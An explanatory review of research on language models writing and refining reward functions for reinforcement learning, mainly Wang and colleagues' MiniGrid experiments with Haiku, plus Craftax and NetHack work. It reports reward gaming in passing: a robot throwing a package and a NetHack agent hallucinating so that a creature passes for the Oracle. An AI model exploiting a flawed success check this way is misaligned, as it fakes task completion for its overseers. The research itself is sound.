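Simulated running tasks have no success signal, so the program records a success rate of 0 however well the agent runs. The high rewards for running therefore trigger the reward-hacking warning after every probe run, which leads Haiku to remove useful parts of the reward function.

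### Looking at what the agent did

Mean reward and success rate can't show whether an agent is walking in circles or opening the door and then getting lost. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in robotics. It compares its method with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes several reward functions, keeps the best and revises it using numerical results. In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package there, which counted as a success, so the numerical results didn't reveal the fault.

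The method first has GPT-5 divide the instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions with a separate component for each subtask. After training, GPT-5 uses videos of each agent to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. It then uses the explanations for the best function to revise the list of subtasks and the code. The process runs for five rounds.

On 12 tabletop tasks, the resulting agents had a success rate of 90% and scored 0.95 out of 1 for following the instructions. On the four humanoid tasks, they followed the instructions better than agents trained with Eureka's rewards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka had a higher success rate on some tasks. The scores for following instructions came from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which may overlook some of the same mistakes as GPT-5.

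In MiniGrid, a program can count how often the agent picks up the key, opens the door and reaches the goal, so a model that watches videos isn't needed. In the example that triggered a false alarm, these counts would show that the agent opened the door in 90% of episodes and reached the goal in 10%. Haiku could infer from them that the first two bonuses were working and the agent was getting stuck in the second room.

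## Measured gains and what explains them

PPO alone almost never solves DoorKey 8×8, but Wang and colleagues' agents reached the goal in nearly every episode with rewards that Haiku had written and revised. The table gives average success rates on five of the nine tasks, each with its standard deviation over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | One-shot reward | Refined reward | Hand-crafted reward |
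|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 ± 0.4% | 85.3 ± 31.4% | 99.7 ± 0.5% | 99.9 ± 0.3% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1% | 58.3 ± 47.3% | 97.6 ± 3.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3% | 31.2 ± 37.1% | 86.7 ± 28.5% | 29.2 ± 17.8% |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7% | 38.2 ± 19.3% | 54.4 ± 13.7% | 63.1 ± 15.6% |
| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2% | 19.9 ± 6.5% | 23.3 ± 7.2% | 17.7 ± 2.9% |

The hand-crafted reward did slightly better than the refined ones on both DoorKey tasks, and it needed no probe runs. Agents with refined rewards reached 80% success sooner in their final training, but that comparison leaves out the episodes spent on probing.

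One-shot rewards were far less reliable. On DoorKey 8×8, the ten runs averaged 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, which is possible only if most of them ended close to 0% or 100%, so about six of Haiku's functions worked and four failed. On DoorKey 5×5, which PPO solves without help, one or two bad functions lowered the average to 85.3%.

Wang and colleagues found a gap between refined and one-shot rewards of 39 points on DoorKey 8×8 (p = 0.03) and 56 points on KeyCorridor (p = 0.003). The p-values are corrected for the number of tests. Each is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two procedures were equally good.

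The KeyCorridor average of 86.7% may still be too high, because the side experiments repeated the default procedure several times, with at most five seeds each, and all of their averages were between 35% and 71%. KeyCorridor is also the only one of the five tasks where refined rewards clearly beat the person's rewards.

### Tasks without a key or a door

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents without any added reward had the highest average. They led agents trained with the refined rewards by 10 points on LavaGap and 4 on FourRooms, which could be chance. They led agents trained with the one-shot rewards by 26 and 7 points, nearly three standard errors in both cases, so the one-shot rewards probably hurt performance. On FourRooms, the hand-crafted reward had the lowest average of the four conditions.

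This fits the idea that added rewards work by getting agents past steps they rarely complete by chance. When a task has no such steps, an added reward helps little and can still mislead the agent. In DoorKey, the goal is always in the right-hand room, so a bonus for moving further right, which Haiku used in its first revision, leads the agent toward the goal. In FourRooms, the goal can be anywhere, so the same bonus would often lead the agent away from it. This explanation of what went wrong is a guess.

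However, the contrast doesn't prove that hidden subgoals are the cause, because LavaGap has one too. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* page, the agent must pass through the gap in the lava, and it earns nothing for doing so. The gap is an unrewarded bottleneck like DoorKey's locked door, but the agent gets through it by chance much more often.

Added rewards bring no benefit in DoorKey 5×5, even though it has the same hidden subgoals as DoorKey 8×8. This also suggests that a hidden subgoal matters only when the agent is unlikely to complete it by accident.

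Added rewards can also help in tasks with nothing to unlock. In Reacher, where a simulated arm has to bring its tip to a target, one-shot rewards raised the success rate from 65% to 77%. This difference also remained significant after correction.

The tasks differ in size, step limit and danger as well as in their subgoals. A direct test would compare DoorKey 8×8 with a version that differs only in having the door open. If Haiku's rewards helped much less with the open door, the locked door would explain the gain. No two of the nine tasks form such a pair. Molinghen and Lenaerts came closer in their laser experiments, where they kept the map fixed and changed only whether the agents earned a reward for crossing a beam.

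### More training or another attempt

Refinement gives Haiku more training episodes, more attempts and more advice than the one-shot condition does. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out which of these matters. The table gives the controls' average success rates, with standard deviations where available.

| Condition | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, 3,000 episodes | 58.3 ± 47.3% | 31.2 ± 37.1% |
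| One-shot, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revisions based on numbers only | 68.6 ± 38.9% | 11.5 ± 10.1% |
| Revisions based on numbers and the list of faults | 87.6 ± 30.6% | 70.7 ± 42.9% |
| Best of three one-shot functions | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Full refinement | 97.6 ± 3.0% | 86.7 ± 28.5% |

Training time doesn't explain the gain on DoorKey 8×8. Agents with one-shot rewards did no better after 4,500 episodes than after 3,000, and agents without added rewards stayed below 5%. The comparison even favours these agents, since they learn from all 4,500 episodes, while the final agent under refinement learns from only 3,000.

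On KeyCorridor, the longer training raised the one-shot average by almost 24 points, closing more than two-fifths of the gap to the refined rewards. Runs varied so widely that this rise could be chance, but it makes the advantage of refinement on this task less certain. Agents without added rewards reached only 12.9% after 4,500 episodes, so the rewards themselves clearly helped.

Letting the model try again also explains little of the gain by itself. In the numbers-only control, Haiku received its code, the success rate and the mean reward, along with a statement that the results were suboptimal and a request for a better function. It did not receive the warnings or the list of common faults. On DoorKey 8×8, the agents did 29 points worse than with full refinement (95% interval 8 to 54). On KeyCorridor, they did 75 points worse (56 to 91), no better than agents without any added reward.

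On KeyCorridor, the revised functions scored 20 points lower than the one-shot functions. This may be chance, but revision could plausibly do harm. A low success rate indicates that something is wrong but not what, so Haiku may remove a useful bonus or add a reward for every step.

### What the list of faults adds

The next control gave Haiku the list of faults as well as the numbers, and left out only the warnings about the latest probe run. This recovered 19 of the 29 points on DoorKey 8×8 and 59 of the 75 on KeyCorridor, though only the KeyCorridor gain is statistically clear.

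The remaining gap between this control and full refinement is the most the warnings could have added. On DoorKey 8×8, the gap comes from one seed, whose run reached 1% without the warnings and 100% with them. The other nine runs without warnings averaged about 97%, the same as full refinement. On KeyCorridor, the gap is 16 points, but the 95% interval runs from −14 to 47. Wang and colleagues conclude that the list is a major ingredient and that the warnings may or may not help.

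People wrote this list, and its items match the faults that Wang and colleagues found in Haiku's earlier functions. One item is a warning about MiniGrid's action numbers. Part of the gain from refinement therefore comes from human experience with the same family of tasks. A user with an unfamiliar environment would lack that experience, and the experiments don't show how much a general list would help.

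### Choosing among several functions

A simpler method is to have Haiku write three reward functions independently, test each in a 500-episode probe run, and train the final agent on the best one. This uses 4,500 episodes, the same number as refinement.

On DoorKey 8×8, the result is close to what chance predicts. If a one-shot function works with probability 0.583, at least one of three works with probability

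1 − (1 − 0.583)³ ≈ 0.93

and the measured success rate was 92.3%. A short probe run was apparently enough to recognise a working function. On KeyCorridor, the same formula gives about 0.67, somewhat more than the measured 60.1%. Refinement had higher averages than this method on both tasks, by 5 and 27 points, but neither difference is statistically clear.

Wang and colleagues also combined selection with revision in a small population search:

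1. Haiku writes two functions, and each gets a probe run of 375 episodes.
2. The program picks the better one by success rate and reward.
3. Haiku writes two revisions of it based on the numbers alone, and each gets a probe run.
4. The best function goes on to full training.

The search uses four requests and 4,500 episodes, the same as refinement at its maximum. Both methods used fuller instructions, which describe the interface completely and briefly advise on avoiding common faults. The search reached 98.4% on DoorKey 8×8, compared with 94.6% for refinement, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 46.5%. These differences could also be due to chance, but they give no reason to prefer refinement.

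Selection has one structural advantage because the population search tests every reward function and can always go back to the best. Refinement never probes a third revision, so it may train the final agent on a worse version than an earlier one.

### Three models with matched instructions

The stricter comparison also used the fuller instructions. It pairs one-shot and refined rewards that start from the same function, and both runs in a pair share a training seed. Each row of the table gives the results for ten pairs.

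| Model | Task | One-shot | Refined | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2 ± 41.8% | 94.6 ± 6.3% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 ± 44.3% | 46.5 ± 37.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1 ± 28.1% | 99.9 ± 0.3% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 ± 21.8% | 99.9 ± 0.3% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
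| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5 ± 1.6% | 99.6 ± 0.7% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 ± 39.9% | 77.9 ± 37.4% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. Running six tests raises the probability of getting at least one low p-value by chance, so the correction multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six.

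For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, the test could hardly have come out otherwise. It asks how often an average difference this large would arise if each pair were equally likely to favour either method. Six of the ten pairs were ties, and the other four all favoured refinement. Four differences can have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, and only two are as one-sided as this (all positive or all negative), so

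p = 2/16 = 0.125

and the corrected value is 6 × 0.125 = 0.75. Larger gains in those four runs would not have changed this. To get below 0.05 after the correction, at least eight pairs would have to differ, all in the same direction.

Refinement fixed all five of Opus 5's weak functions without noticeably damaging the other 15, so the result doesn't show that refinement is useless for Opus 5. The refined agents scored 99% or 100% in every run, so the six ties mean that six of the first functions were already that good. Refinement raised the scores of the other four by an average of 39 points. On DoorKey 8×8, the one-shot figures are consistent with nine functions that reached 100% and one that reached about 11%, which refinement also fixed.

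The other rows have different problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first functions for DoorKey 8×8 left almost no room for improvement. The intervals for Haiku and DeepSeek on KeyCorridor are wide because revision raised the success rate a lot in some runs and lowered it a lot in others.

Such damage is possible because the procedure usually requires the model to revise its function three times, whether or not the function needs changing. Only two of the 60 refinement runs reached the success rate that stops the procedure early. Opus 5 made its revisions without damaging its functions, but Haiku may not have.

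Wang and colleagues caution against ranking the models based on two tasks. Still, on KeyCorridor, results with refined rewards from Opus 5 and Haiku differ by 53 points, more than four standard errors. On that task, the choice of model seems to matter more than whether the rewards are one-shot or refined.

Haiku's refined rewards also did much worse on KeyCorridor here than in the main experiment, 46.5% against 86.7%, although the new instructions describe the interface more fully. Part of the drop is probably chance, given the low averages in the side experiments. The fuller instructions also omit the advice to track progress by position, which may have contributed. In the test without event text, where agents reached 86.8% on this task, Haiku's functions relied more on position and on what the agent was carrying. Nobody has tested the effect of that advice.

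### The reward function or luck in training

Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each of the 25 combinations of five reward functions and five seeds, so that they could separate the effect of the reward function from luck in training.

If the function decides everything, each function gets about the same success rate with all five seeds. If luck in training decides, the five functions have similar averages. The analysis divides the variation into three parts: differences between functions, differences between seeds, and a remainder. The variance due to the functions is

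(MS of functions − MS of remainder) / 5

where MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. The MS of functions is five times the variance of the five function averages. The MS of the remainder measures the variation left after subtracting the average effects of function and seed. It includes cases where a function works with one seed but fails with another.

| Task | Share due to the function (95% interval) | Share due to the seed | Remainder |
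|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% (66–100%) | 0% (0–13%) | 4% (0–26%) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90%) | 0% (0–51%) | 50% (6–94%) |

On DoorKey 8×8, the seed rarely changed whether a reward function worked. In a simpler check, Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on a single function, and the standard deviation was 0.3 points. With one seed and ten different functions, it was 47.5 points. An agent that fails on this task therefore probably needs a new reward function rather than another seed.

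The interval is wide because the study includes only five functions. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same functions and seeds. If three functions worked and two failed, about 8% of the samples would contain only working functions, and in those samples the choice of function would seem to make almost no difference.

The KeyCorridor estimate is too uncertain to show which part is largest. A large remainder would mean that the same function can succeed with one seed and fail with another. A single probe run would then be a poor test of a function, which may be one reason the best of three did worse on KeyCorridor than the formula predicts.

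The share due to the reward function was only 19% for Reacher and 7% for a simulated hopping robot, also with wide intervals. If those estimates are roughly right, even a much better reward function would help less on tasks like these.

A person wrote one hand-crafted function per task, so the spread of 17.8 points on KeyCorridor reflects only luck in training. It doesn't measure how much better or worse another person's function might have been. Haiku's average, by contrast, comes from ten different functions.

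### Adding a novelty bonus

When Wang and colleagues added an RND exploration bonus to Haiku's one-shot rewards on DoorKey 8×8, the success rate fell from 58.3% to 0.1%, so even agents whose reward function would have worked without the bonus must have failed. One might expect the bonus to help, because an intermediate reward helps only after the agent has reached the subgoal by chance, and exploring more should make that more likely.

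Agents with RND alone also reached 0.1% in the main experiment, which suggests that the novelty bonus outweighed the rewards for the key and the door. If the bonus again averages 0.02 per step, an agent that wanders until the step limit earns about 2.0 after discounting. One that gets 0.2 for the key, gets 0.3 for the door and reaches the goal at step 24 earns only about 1.65, including the novelty bonus.

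*LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) reports the opposite result on the same task. The agent describes the objects it sees to Llama 3.2, which rates from 0 to 10 how much the new situation helps with the mission. The program stores each answer to avoid asking the same question twice.

The novelty bonus comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into a probability distribution. The further this distribution is from a standard bell curve, the larger the bonus. The agent trains on the weighted sum

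total reward = environment's reward + β₁ · novelty bonus + β₂ · Llama's rating

| | Wang and colleagues | Quadros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the language model supplies | A reward function, written before training | A rating of each new observation during training |
| Novelty bonus | RND | Variational autoencoder |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | A2C, a simpler relative of PPO |
| What they compare the combination with | The language model's reward alone | The novelty bonus alone |
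| Measure | Success rate | Average reward |

The comparison in the fourth row matters most. Wang and colleagues asked whether a novelty bonus improves a language model's reward, while Quadros and colleagues asked whether a language model's ratings improve a novelty bonus. Both results could be correct, because a weak novelty method might benefit from the ratings even if the ratings would work better alone. Quadros and colleagues state that the combination beats each part alone, but they show no runs with only the ratings.

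Their evidence for a gain is also weak. They trained three agents per method and report average rewards of about 0.3 to 0.4 for the combination and 0.2 to 0.3 for the novelty bonus alone. Of the agents with only the novelty bonus, one often earned close to 0.7, the best result of any agent, another earned 0.2 to 0.4, and the third learned nothing. With the combination, two agents earned 0.3 to 0.5 and one nearly failed. Judging by these descriptions, the two methods should have about the same average, so the reported advantage is doubtful.

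Llama's ratings also carry a risk of reward flooding because the agent earns them on every step. An agent standing in front of the key could repeatedly collect a high rating without picking up the key.

Better evidence that the two kinds of reward can work together comes from outside MiniGrid. Castanyer and colleagues added RND to their reward machines in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, and got better results in most of the tasks. They multiplied the novelty bonus by 0.01, while the rewards in their machine range from 0.2 to 1.5, so the bonus was less likely to outweigh them.

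*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a novelty bonus can help. GPT-4 compared pairs of images and chose the more interesting one, and a network learned to predict these choices. The agent earned a reward for interesting situations and a bonus for those where its own predictions were uncertain.

They tested this in KeyRoom, a task from the game collection MiniHack in which the agent must fetch a key in a large room and unlock a smaller one. With only the reward for interesting situations, the agent often picked up the key but then explored too little to find the door. When the uncertainty bonus was added, it unlocked the door and reached the exit more often. In a similar task with a locked chest, the agent without the bonus carried the key to the chest and stayed there, because being near the chest already counted as interesting and opening it would have ended the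 episode.

In a simulation of a robot at a desk, Sancaktar and colleagues tried six pairs of fixed weights for the two rewards. The robot's behaviour varied widely with the weights, and no pair did better than their method, which changes the weights during an episode. In ordinary situations, that method rewards the agent only for finding something interesting. Once a situation scores in the top quarter or so, the uncertainty bonus takes over and the agent tries new things there.

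The drop to 0.1% on DoorKey 8×8 is therefore probably due more to poor balancing of the novelty and subgoal rewards than to a basic conflict between them. A fairer test would add RND to one of Haiku's working reward functions with a coefficient of 0.01, which did no harm on DoorKey 5×5. A few runs would show whether the bonus helps or hurts, because a working function gives nearly the same result with every seed on DoorKey 8×8.

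## Why the benefit fades on long tasks

On four of the nine MiniGrid tasks, agents almost never succeeded without an added reward, and they still failed in most episodes after Wang and colleagues added rewards for intermediate steps. The table gives the average success rates, with standard deviations over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | One-shot reward | Refined reward | Hand-crafted reward |
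|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 ± 0.3% | 15.8 ± 7.8% | 24.3 ± 10.3% | 18.9 ± 5.2% |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | 0.5 ± 0.7% | 7.4 ± 5.0% | 6.6 ± 2.3% | 6.5 ± 3.1% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.7 ± 0.8% | 0.6 ± 1.0% | 0.8 ± 0.8% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.5 ± 1.0% | 0.3 ± 0.7% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |

The differences between columns in the last two rows mean very little. Each figure covers 1,000 episodes (the last 100 from each of ten runs), so a success rate of 0.8% is eight successes.

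The result on UnlockPickup is a partial success. The rise from 0.1% to 24.3% is far too large to be chance, and 4,500 episodes without an added reward brought the agents only to 0.3%. But no run came close to solving the task. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 10.3 points, the best refined run can have reached at most 54%. On DoorKey 8×8, most of Haiku's one-shot functions either worked or failed completely, so picking a good one nearly solved the task. On UnlockPickup, though, training on the best of three functions gave 24.3%, the same as refinement. Something seems to limit every run, whichever function Haiku writes.

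### Five possible causes

Two consecutive rewards may be too far apart for random play to get from one to the next. If random play gets through a stage once in 10,000 tries, an agent with 3,000 episodes has about a 26% chance of getting through it at least once, even with a bonus at the end. PPO also needs more than one success to learn from.

BlockedUnlockPickup probably contains such a gap, and a bonus for the key could widen it. An agent that has learned to fetch the key first must drop the key, pick up the ball, put it down elsewhere, pick up the key again and unlock the door. The agent has already collected the key bonus, so unless the reward function also rewards moving the ball, it earns nothing until the door opens.

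The gap may also be wide because the reward function leaves out a required step. However, GPT-4o's reward machine for BlockedUnlockPickup gave no reward for putting the ball in a useful place, and Castanyer and colleagues' agents still learned the task within 10 million steps. Leaving out a step can therefore slow learning without making the task impossible. This is more likely to be a problem in MultiRoom-N6, because a function based on Wang and colleagues' count of one subgoal would give no bonus for any of the five doors. Their paper prints functions only for DoorKey 8×8, but they also released the others, so anyone could check how many doors Haiku rewarded.

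Small errors compound over many stages. An agent that completes each stage 90% of the time gets through three stages in 73% of episodes, ten in 35% and thirty in 4%. But the hard MiniGrid tasks have only a handful of stages, so this can't be the whole explanation. UnlockPickup has four stages, and a success rate of 24.3% corresponds to an average of about 70% per stage. At that rate, agents would complete all six stages of BlockedUnlockPickup in about 12% of episodes, but they did so in less than 1%, so at least one of those stages must be much harder than the others.

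In UnlockPickup, agents with refined rewards probably fail mostly after they open the door, when they have to drop the key and pick up the box. On DoorKey 8×8, they fetched the key, unlocked the door and reached the goal in 97.6% of episodes. If they handle the key and the door about as well in UnlockPickup, those steps can't account for most of their failures. Training may also make it harder to learn to drop the key. Dropping it too early delays the bonus for the door, so an agent that has learned to unlock the door has also learned to avoid "drop".

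Discounting shrinks a distant reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away has about 5% of its original value, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so a slow first success in UnlockPickup teaches the agent very little. But discounting doesn't explain the result in MultiRoom-N6, where an episode lasts at most 120 steps and the reward retains at least about 30% of its value. Milestone bonuses also reduce the problem, since each one only has to influence the actions taken since the previous bonus.

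Finally, the step limit or the agent's memory may reduce the benefit. In MultiRoom-N6, the agent has an average of 20 steps per room to find the next door, walk to it and open it. That is enough for an agent that has learned the task but leaves little time for exploring. The other three tasks allow 288 or 576 steps for a few small rooms, so the limit is less likely to matter there.

Wang and colleagues don't report whether the agent's network has a memory. Without one, an agent in ObstructedMaze-2Dlh can't remember where it saw the door that matches its key. But KeyCorridor also requires the agent to search for a key and return to a locked door, and agents with refined rewards often solved it. So a lack of memory would make a small maze harder, but apparently not impossible.

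No single cause fits all four tasks. The short time limit and unrewarded doors fit MultiRoom-N6 best, a wide gap around the ball fits BlockedUnlockPickup, and a weak step after the door fits UnlockPickup. For ObstructedMaze-2Dlh, the short training is also a good candidate, because other researchers' agents needed 200 million steps on the slightly harder 2Dlhb.

### Whether a better reward function would help

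The results with hand-crafted rewards suggest that Haiku's knowledge isn't the problem. Whoever wrote those rewards presumably knew every required step, yet agents trained on them did no better on any of the four tasks than agents trained on Haiku's rewards. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward shaping alone cannot solve BlockedUnlockPickup.

The argument is weaker because the hand-crafted rewards weren't close to the best possible on KeyCorridor, where Haiku's refined rewards clearly beat them. A person can know all the steps and still write a poor reward function. Since the hand-crafted rewards failed as well as Haiku's, a lack of knowledge about what the key was for is unlikely to explain Haiku's failure, but a better reward function might still work.

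Robotics provides another case where an expert's reward was far from the best. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to divide a task into subtasks and write two functions. One identifies the current subtask from the robot's state, and the other, Φ, measures progress through the whole task. The robot's reward is

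γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus for success

which is potential-based shaping plus a sparse reward. Because Φ also changes within a subtask, for instance as the gripper approaches an object, the robot doesn't have to complete a whole subtask by chance before it earns anything. It also receives a short description of its current subtask, such as "grasp object".

On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, robots trained this way succeeded nearly every time. The comparison methods, including training on the simulator's expert-written reward, stayed below 15%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the subtask descriptions but switched to the expert's reward, most of the advantage disappeared. When they used Φ itself as the reward at every step, instead of the change in Φ, reward flooding occurred again, and the total reward kept rising while the success rate first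 rose and then fell.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on robot tasks. These tasks have only a few subtasks, and the robot's state includes the positions of the relevant objects. An agent in ObstructedMaze can't measure its distance to a key it has never seen, so a progress function would be harder to write there.

A stronger language model might also write better reward functions for the hard MiniGrid tasks. Wang and colleagues tried those tasks only with Haiku 4.5. They also tried Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where its refined rewards led to a much higher success rate than Haiku's.

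The cheapest way to find out what goes wrong is to record how many episodes complete each step. If agents in UnlockPickup open the door in 95% of episodes and drop the key in 30%, errors spread evenly over the stages can't be the main cause. Researchers could then keep one reward function fixed and change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
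| A gap is too wide | Start some episodes from a saved state just before the difficult step | Agents learn that step within the same number of episodes |
| A milestone is missing | Add a hand-checked bonus for every required step, including clearing the doorway | Agents get past the step that had no bonus |
| The reward is too distant | Raise the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 | Success rises most where episodes are long |
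| The step limit is too short | Double the limit | Success rises in MultiRoom-N6 but hardly at all in the other tasks |
| The agent needs a memory | Use a network that remembers earlier observations | Success rises most in ObstructedMaze-2Dlh |
| Haiku writes poor functions | Have Opus 5 write the rewards and change nothing else | Success rises without more training |

### Craftax

In longer games, researchers seldom rely on a single reward function. Many use Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. Craftax-Classic is a faster version, and the full Craftax adds eight lower floors with stronger enemies.

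Du and colleagues published an early attempt, ELLM, in 2023. A language model suggests goals for the agent's current situation, and the agent earns a reward when a description of what it just did is similar to a suggestion. Zhang and colleagues point out that requesting new suggestions on every step is expensive. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that needs far fewer requests. After 5 million steps in Craftax-Classic, agents trained with this method scored higher than those trained with ELLM or plain PPO and unlocked later achievements, but they collected hardly any more reward. The reward counts achievements, so an agent can earn much of it from easy ones.

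Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, used a language model to divide the game into skills. The method works as follows:

1. The language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills, such as making a stone pickaxe. For each skill, it lists what the agent needs beforehand and what the skill produces and uses up. It also writes a reward function and a test for completion.
2. A planning program puts the skills in an order that leads to the goal.
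3. PPO trains the skills one after another. To practise a new skill, the agent first carries out the earlier ones. PPO keeps training those too, so that the agent doesn't forget them.
4. After the first successes with a skill, the language model compares its list of requirements with what the agent actually had and used, and corrects the list.
5. In some episodes, the agent starts from a saved state in which the earlier skills are already complete.

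The table compares this method with six ordinary learning methods after a billion steps, which took about an hour on one H100 chip. The first row gives the best of the six for each goal.

| Method | Collect a diamond (Classic) | Eat a grown plant (Classic) | Enter the dungeon | Enter the Gnomish Mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary method | 46.9% | 55.3% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| SCALAR | 88.2% | 91.7% | 58.4% | 9.1% |
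| Without saved states | 88.2% | 90.7% | 58.9% | 1.3% |
| Without saved states or corrections | 67.3% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 0.0% |

The ordinary methods already received intermediate rewards, one for every achievement in the game. SCALAR's advantage comes from focusing training on the steps that lead to one goal. But its agents skip fights with zombies because entering the dungeon doesn't require them, and Zabounidis and colleagues think this is why they are worse at surviving on the way there.

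Saved states made little difference for the diamond, which the agent can reach quickly, but a large difference for the Gnomish Mines. Reaching the dungeon takes about 500 steps, and the agent must then kill eight orcs before it can go further. The share of training spent on the orcs or the entrance to the mines rose from almost none without saved states to over 60% when nearly every new attempt began from one. Memory also seemed to help. A version whose network remembers past observations entered the mines in 8.2% of episodes without any saved states, but the three ordinary methods with a memory never entered them.

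One wrong requirement in the language model's list can greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. In one test, Zabounidis and colleagues changed the recipe for an iron pickaxe so that it needed two pieces of iron instead of one. The share of agents that found a diamond fell from 88.1% to 5.4%, then recovered to 86.1% after the language model corrected its list.

The manual can also leave out requirements. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the manual doesn't mention that the agent has to eat, drink and sleep in the meantime. The language model added these needs only after seeing successful episodes. The long wait also makes discounting a serious problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for eating the plant is worth 0.2% of its full value at the time of planting, and no milestone makes the plant grow faster.

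### When completing a step makes the next one harder

In a long game, how an agent completes one stage affects how well it does in the next. An agent that rushes to collect iron may reach it with little health left and a monster nearby, earn the bonus for the iron, and then die. SCALAR reduces this problem by giving each skill some credit for the rewards of the skills after it.

Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, illustrates the trade-off with two ways of completing a subgoal. One works 90% of the time but leaves the agent so weak that it goes on to finish in only 20% of cases. The other works 80% of the time and leaves it well supplied, with a 50% chance of finishing:

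0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18

0.8 · 0.5 = 0.40

A bonus for the subgoal alone favours the way that leads to fewer than half as many finished games.

Gallego's coding agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a program that plays Craftax, looked at the results and revised the program. The agents weren't trained on rewards, but the experiment is still informative here because they faced the same choice of what to measure. When they saw only the total reward or how often the program reached the deepest floor it could get to, the program reached the last floor in 0.29% of test games. Measuring each floor separately raised this to 10.45%. The agents then restarted games from saved states and judged each revision by whether the program eventually reached the last floor. After this and several further stages of revision, it did so in 50.49% of games.

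There are eight descents between the first floor and the last, so the program's average success per descent rose from about 48% to 92%. This improvement took 11.8 million tokens of model output. Across the revisions, the program tended to reach the last floor less often when it reached the next floor more often. A designer who rewards each floor separately could therefore see better results at every milestone but fewer finished games.

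Judging revisions by the final result works only if the program sometimes reaches the end. Gallego also had a coding agent start from scratch with the most advanced form of feedback. The agent tried 31 revisions and kept none, because the program never reached the last floor, so every revision scored zero.

### NetHack

NetHack is an older dungeon game with a much larger set of creatures, objects and rules. *Motif* (2023) describes a way to get a reward from a language model without asking it to write code. The model sees two messages from the game, such as one about a staircase and one about solid stone, and chooses the one that suggests more progress. A network then learns a reward r for each message so that

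probability of preferring a to b = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

A reward of 1 for the staircase and 0 for the stone gives a 73% preference for the staircase. The agent then trains on the network's reward, so the language model isn't needed during play.

One test task was to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent learned to make itself hallucinate, which can make another creature look like the Oracle. The game's test checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so this counted as a success. Agents trained with earlier methods had never found the trick. So better exploration exposed a fault in the final reward, which designers usually treat as the reliable part.

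In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) compared agents trained on one such reward per task with agents that had separate skills. The researchers described five skills in words: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. Llama 3.1 supplied the preferences for each skill's reward and wrote the code that determines when a skill starts and stops. For each new task, it wrote a short program to switch between the trained skills, and the agent needed no further training. The table gives success rates for reaching three places in the dungeon.

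| Place | One reward from a language model per task | Task reward plus game score | Separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 9% | 3.2% | 46% |
| Delphi, the Oracle's level | 2% | 0% | 29% |
| Minetown | 0% | 0% | 7.2% |

The difference was even clearer on tasks with several conditions. In one, the agent had to find the Gnomish Mines, get hungry, eat there, and only then travel to Delphi. Agents with separate skills succeeded in 7.9% of attempts at this task, and in 7.1% and 24.8% of attempts at two others. Agents with a single reward never succeeded at any of the three. With separate skills, the program keeps track of what the agent has already done, so the network doesn't have to.

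The skills depended on one another during training. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate episodes, the agent never learned to earn much of the reward for most of them. An agent that can't find the stairs rarely meets a shopkeeper, so it gets little practice at trading. Training all five skills in the same episodes solved this, because the agent learned the simple ones first and used them to reach places where it could practise the others.

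People did more of the work here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because people chose the five skills and described roughly how to alternate between them during training. Reusing the same skills for every task saves computing time, whereas each agent trained for a single task needed several days of computing on graphics chips.

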